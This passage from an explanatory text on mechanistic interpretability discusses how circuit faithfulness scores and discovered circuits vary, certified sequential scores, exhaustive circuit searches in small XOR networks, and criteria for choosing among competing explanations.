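According to *The Neuroscience Lens*, double dissociation is the specificity test that researchers most consistently skip. The Pythia-410M study made part of the comparison in one direction by removing heads chosen on artificial prompts and measuring the damage to a separate language task. It would also need the reverse comparison to establish a double dissociation.

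### How much the scores and circuits vary

By 2024, researchers had published faithfulness scores for several circuits, but the scores were hard to compare. Miller and colleagues examined seven studies and found that no two used the same method. They then tested the IOI circuit again in different ways:

- Ablating individual connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. With separate treatment of each token position, the median was well above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.
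- Resampling whole heads gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions named in the circuit.
- Scores were higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence, and they rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score for the IOI circuit too.

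Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that this variation is largely harmless, because extremely bad scores often come from how the score is defined. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although the two differ by less than one logit. This explains the outliers better than it explains the wide middle range.

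Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed the test, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search to check whether it found the same circuit. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common.

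| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average share of inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again, with repeats, from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The paraphrasing figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Wu and colleagues, however, find that different templates tend to activate different circuits, and they doubt that a single circuit could cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

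Some of the instability comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Small changes in these scores can move a connection across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Better estimates should therefore reduce the instability, and Wu and colleagues report that the results of their own search method vary substantially less when they draw new prompts.

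The search settings mattered even more. On Greater-Than, in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of the same method produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. Yet each circuit agreed with the full model on about 80% of inputs, so that score gave almost no reason to prefer either. On IOI, the circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so we can infer little from their instability about circuits that work.

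Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and treating a circuit as stable if the average index is above 0.8, a threshold they call tentative. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its other connections change from one dataset to the next.

### Hypothesis tests and certified scores

Researchers can use a hypothesis test to check whether chance could explain a circuit's score. For example, a researcher might score 999 random circuits of the same size and find that four do at least as well as the proposed one. With the proposed circuit included in the count, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so luck in choosing the parts is an unlikely explanation. Shi and colleagues introduced formal tests of circuit faithfulness in 2024. Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests apply to a fixed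 circuit, so a good result does not show that a search on new prompts would find the same one.

Asiaee's method, published in July 2026, addresses another problem. Researchers often watch a score as the results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. The method has four steps:

1. State which inputs and which interventions the claim covers.
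2. Choose a score between 0 and 1 for each test.
3. Run tests at random from the stated range, updating a confidence interval after each one.
4. Stop whenever the whole interval lies above the target.

At the 95% level, the chance that the interval ever excludes the true average is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks it. A simple version of this guarantee makes the interval much wider. After 2,000 tests, it extends 0.070 either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for an ordinary interval of the same type.

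A more efficient version uses betting. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether results will fall above or below that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method discards any value for which the gambler reaches 20. The remaining values form the interval. When results vary little, the method discards wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's tests on IOI, the interval after 2,000 prompts extended only about 0.005 either side of its center.

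The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. It corrects for this by giving less weight to results from interventions chosen more often than they would be under the stated range. This approach helps to find failures, but in one comparison it raised the number of tests needed to certify a good score from 64 to 131.

The IOI results show the limits of the guarantee. Asiaee took corrupted runs, restored the clean outputs of circuits with 3 to 13 heads, and measured how much of the clean logit difference returned.

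| Circuit | Average recovery | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Tests to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Both circuits receive the certificate, although the smaller one contains none of the heads that work out which name to copy. As usual in denoising, the name movers' clean outputs already include the results of that work, so one cannot tell from the score that the earlier heads are missing. The score also counts any recovery above 1 as 1, which hides overshooting. Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate of the chosen score and does not show that the score measures the right thing. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one also needs a stricter threshold. For 20 circuits, the simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5% error by 20.

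### An exhaustive search in small networks

More data and better statistics make a score more precise, but several different circuits may still have perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

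They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by working forwards through its neurons, listing every logic gate that a neuron's activations could represent given the gates before it. This produced an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

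They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". The researchers took two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values, testing each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

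As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms grew from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. The true totals are probably higher, because in these larger comparisons the search skipped the circuits that kept most of the network.

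Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Redundancy and loose criteria

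These counts combine two kinds of non-uniqueness. The model with branches A and B has three perfectly faithful circuits: A alone, B alone, and both together. This variety comes from the model itself, because either branch is enough. Only the circuit with both branches passes the completeness test, so redundancy does not prevent a single answer here.

Loose criteria can produce many explanations even without redundancy. The search for XOR circuits required only that each circuit work on its own, so a working circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection would count as two. A minimality test would remove the larger one. The published counts don't show how many of the 85 circuits have such extra connections and how many are real alternatives.

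Redundancy cannot explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations, because in that case the parts are fixed. The variety comes from the freedom to choose which activations stand for 0 and which for 1. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at 0.2 | Cut-off at 0.45 | Cut-off at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
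| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Apparent function | | OR | Copy of the first input | AND |

An intervention can distinguish these readings. Changing the neuron from 0.5 to 0.4 should affect later steps if the neuron copies the first input, but not if it computes OR or AND. The 159 matches to algorithms had already passed interventions of this type, so stricter testing reduces the problem but may not remove it. Some of those matches may not be competing explanations, since a value that passes from one layer to the next could produce a match in each layer. As discussed earlier, almost any algorithm can match if the map is flexible enough.

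### Accepting several explanations or requiring one

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses. The pragmatic one is to accept several explanations as long as they help predict and control the network's behaviour. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

The IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two names are introduced and before John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. In a control where the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. These results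 confirm the prediction, but any explanation that includes a detector for repeated names would lead to the same prediction, so they are not evidence for these 26 heads over another set with such a detector.

Controlling a model requires a more complete explanation than predicting its behaviour. Suppose one researcher believes that A is the whole mechanism and another believes that B is. Both will predict the intact model equally well, but if either deletes their own branch to disable the behaviour, the other branch will still produce it. The pragmatic response therefore works only if researchers state which interventions the explanation has to cover. If the goal is to disable a behaviour, these must include the removals in the completeness test.

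The stricter response is to add criteria until one explanation remains. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because this still left more than one explanation in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, add requirements on the intermediate steps. Their four axioms cover two comparisons, each made for single steps and for all the steps up to a given point:

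- The value that the proposed algorithm computes must match the value read from the network's activations.
- Replacing the network's own computation with the algorithm's must leave the output unchanged.

The cumulative versions matter because small errors build up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The replacement test would also catch some of the arbitrary cut-offs in the table above. To test the OR reading, a researcher would replace 0.4, 0.5 and 1 with a single value, and the output would change if later layers treat them differently.

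Palumbo and colleagues report that two interpretations satisfy the axioms, one of a network that does modular addition and one of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They estimate each error rate with a confidence interval. They regard the axioms as a minimum that may not always be sufficient, and they do not claim that only one interpretation can satisfy them.

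Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without choosing an interpretation of either. They make variants of each model and check whether they can tell from a variant's internal activations which model it came from. A score near 1 means that the activations do not distinguish the models. On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. However, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering parts outside the known circuits, assuming that those parts don't affect how the model does the task. That assumption may be false if a circuit omits a backup, so the comparison still depends on having a complete circuit.
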